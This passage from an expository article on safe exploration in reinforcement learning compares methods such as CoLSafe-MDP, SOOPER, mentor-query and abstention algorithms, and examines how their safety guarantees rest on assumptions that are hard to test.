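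Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with an older method, SNO-MDP, in two simulations. On a randomly generated 20-by-20 grid, neither method entered an unsafe cell. The second simulation used a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, in which slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe and made up a sixth of the cells. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without entering an unsafe cell, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe cell once.

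The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the old one. The Martian grid has only 1,600 cells, so either the counts or the description of the grid must be wrong.

SNO-MDP had one violation even though it too has a safety proof. Murali and colleagues had to change its published settings to reproduce its earlier results, and a proof does not cover settings that don't match the terrain. Their own method has the same weakness. They used an L of 0.08 on the random grid and kept it for Mars, which assumes that the tangent of the slope changes by at most 0.08 between neighbouring cells. A crater could easily have a sharper edge than that, and the absence of violations on one map doesn't show that the assumption was true.

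### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues' method, SOOPER, starts with a whole policy instead of a set of safe states. This cautious policy is learned from a simulator or recorded data. It doesn't have to perform well, but it has to keep costs low from any situation the learner might get into.

Before each exploratory action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the safety budget, it takes the action. Otherwise it switches to the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. SOOPER takes the action if the pessimistic estimate is 5, but not if it is 7.

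The learner also practises in a model of the world built from its own data. Simulated attempts end whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the learner then gets a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn. This encourages it to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the cautious policy. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, and the data it collects there let it rely on the cautious policy less often.

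SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five simulated tasks, where the dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It did at least as well as any other method that also stayed within the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward in five training runs and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

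The guarantee applies to each episode with high probability, but it limits only the episode's *expected* cost, so a learner can meet it and still hit a tyre occasionally. The proof also assumes that the true dynamics always lie within the model's margin of error. The practical version estimates that margin from disagreement between several neural networks, which may all be wrong in the same way. The car was also reset after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

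### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

All of these methods need prior knowledge of what is safe, but a learner with a mentor can start with much less. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's impossibility theorem shows that asking the mentor only rarely is not enough in general, but they also give an algorithm that works when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern.

The learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. For example, the mentor may brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance, and the learner has to work out the distance. In each round:

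1. The learner picks a candidate policy at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and looks up the action it proposes.
2. It finds the most similar input in its memory for which the mentor took that same action.
3. If even that input is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

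The algorithm also occasionally asks the mentor at random to keep checking the candidate policies. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it never needs to encounter a catastrophe or a near miss.

The proof assumes local generalization. If the learner copies an action the mentor took in a different situation, the chance of catastrophe is higher than if it did what the mentor would do now, but by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose L is 0.01 and the learner asks the mentor whenever the distance exceeds 0.1. Each wrong action then adds at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe. The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and 20 of them over the whole run would add at most 0.02.

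As runs get longer, the learner's total extra risk (its regret) and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both go to zero. Avoiding catastrophe requires this strict limit on regret. The result holds if the class of policies is simple enough, meaning that it has finite VC or Littlestone dimension. In the VC case, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The learner is only as safe as its mentor, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest avoiding an application if no mentor is almost always safe.

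The rates depend heavily on how many numbers describe an input. With one number, the bound on questions grows like T^(5/6), or about 100,000 in a million rounds if we ignore constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, it grows like T^(41/42), or about 720,000. The bound on extra risk then shrinks like T^(−1/21) and would reach 1% only after 10^42 rounds. A doctor who had to answer questions in 72% of rounds would gain little over treating the patients herself.

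In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to tasks in which actions change the situation and nothing is reset. The main idea is that if R bounds the total chance that the learner's mistakes take it off the mentor's course, the learner loses at most about T × R in reward over T rounds. The average loss per round is therefore at most about R, which goes to zero as T grows.

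They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires perfect measurements of how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains an unsolved problem. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped just above 3 mm, a learner that compared only sizes would wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray alike. The mentor must also answer before the learner acts, which a doctor reviewing a treatment plan can do but a safety driver at 100 km/h often cannot.

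### Abstaining outside a trusted region

A learner with no mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm for this case. In their model, the learner either abstains or commits to an existing policy.

The algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar inputs, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and tracks the average reward from committing in each one. It stops committing in a cell only when an optimistic estimate of the reward there is negative.

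In a million rounds with inputs described by one number, the radius is 13.8 and each cell is 0.01 wide. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single commitment inside the region can lose at most about 13.8, which the learner can make up for in that many rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution.

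The drawback is that the learner abstains often when strange inputs are common. If the chance of a distance greater than z is 1/z, as in the earlier example, about 7% of inputs fall outside the region, and the learner abstains on all of them, even if committing would have been right.

Inside the region, the algorithm commits without caution the first time it sees an input in any cell. Suppose committing in one cell loses 5 on average, with noise of typical size 1. By the paper's formula with standard constants, the algorithm would usually need about five bad results, and up to about 18, before it stopped committing there. That is acceptable if each bad result is a damaged factory part, but not if it is an injured patient.

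Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, no error is catastrophic for every length of run, because a long enough run can absorb any finite loss. But a death doesn't become acceptable because the fleet will drive for longer, so their method suits losses that are large but recoverable, and only where abstaining is safe. A trading program can usually decline a trade, but a car on a freeway can't simply stop.

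### Assumptions that nobody can test safely

A critic can object that each of these guarantees depends on an assumption that nobody can test without taking the risk the guarantee is supposed to prevent. A doctor would have to stimulate the patient above 5.2 mA to check that comfort never falls by more than 1.5 per mA beyond that current. A car would have to drive on an unfamiliar road to check that it is similar to a familiar one.

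Any proof that an algorithm is safe depends on assumptions about the world, and better mathematics will not remove that dependence. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, a learner without assumptions can only guess. A hospital considering a "provably safe" algorithm should therefore ask what the proof assumes before asking for the proof itself.

Some assumptions, however, are easier to defend than others. The conservative bandit's assumption that no round can do more harm than an ordinary failure is plainly false for a fatal crash. An engineer can check assumptions about a car's stopping distances on an empty test track. Evidence gathered in a different setting can still mislead, as when tests of TGN1412 in monkeys failed to predict its harm to people.

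Trials inside the safe set can also prove an assumption wrong before anyone gets hurt. If comfort falls by 2 between 2 and 3 mA, and the difference is too large to be noise, then L cannot be 1.5 and the doctor should stop expanding the set. A smooth response up to 5 mA doesn't prove that the assumption holds at higher currents, because a different nerve might start to respond at 5.1 mA.

A designer who is unsure of L can set it higher. In the stimulation example, doubling L from 1.5 to 3 lowers the highest current certified as safe after the first test from 4 mA to 3 mA. Doubling L again, to 6, lowers it to 2.5 mA. The patient may miss a better setting, but the designer can see how much each extra margin of safety reduces exploration.

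Designers can also add protections that still work when the assumption is false. In the spinal-cord trials, supervising therapists could intervene even if the algorithm's model was wrong, and short stimulations limited the harm from any one mistake. Sentinel dosing similarly limits harm in early drug trials.
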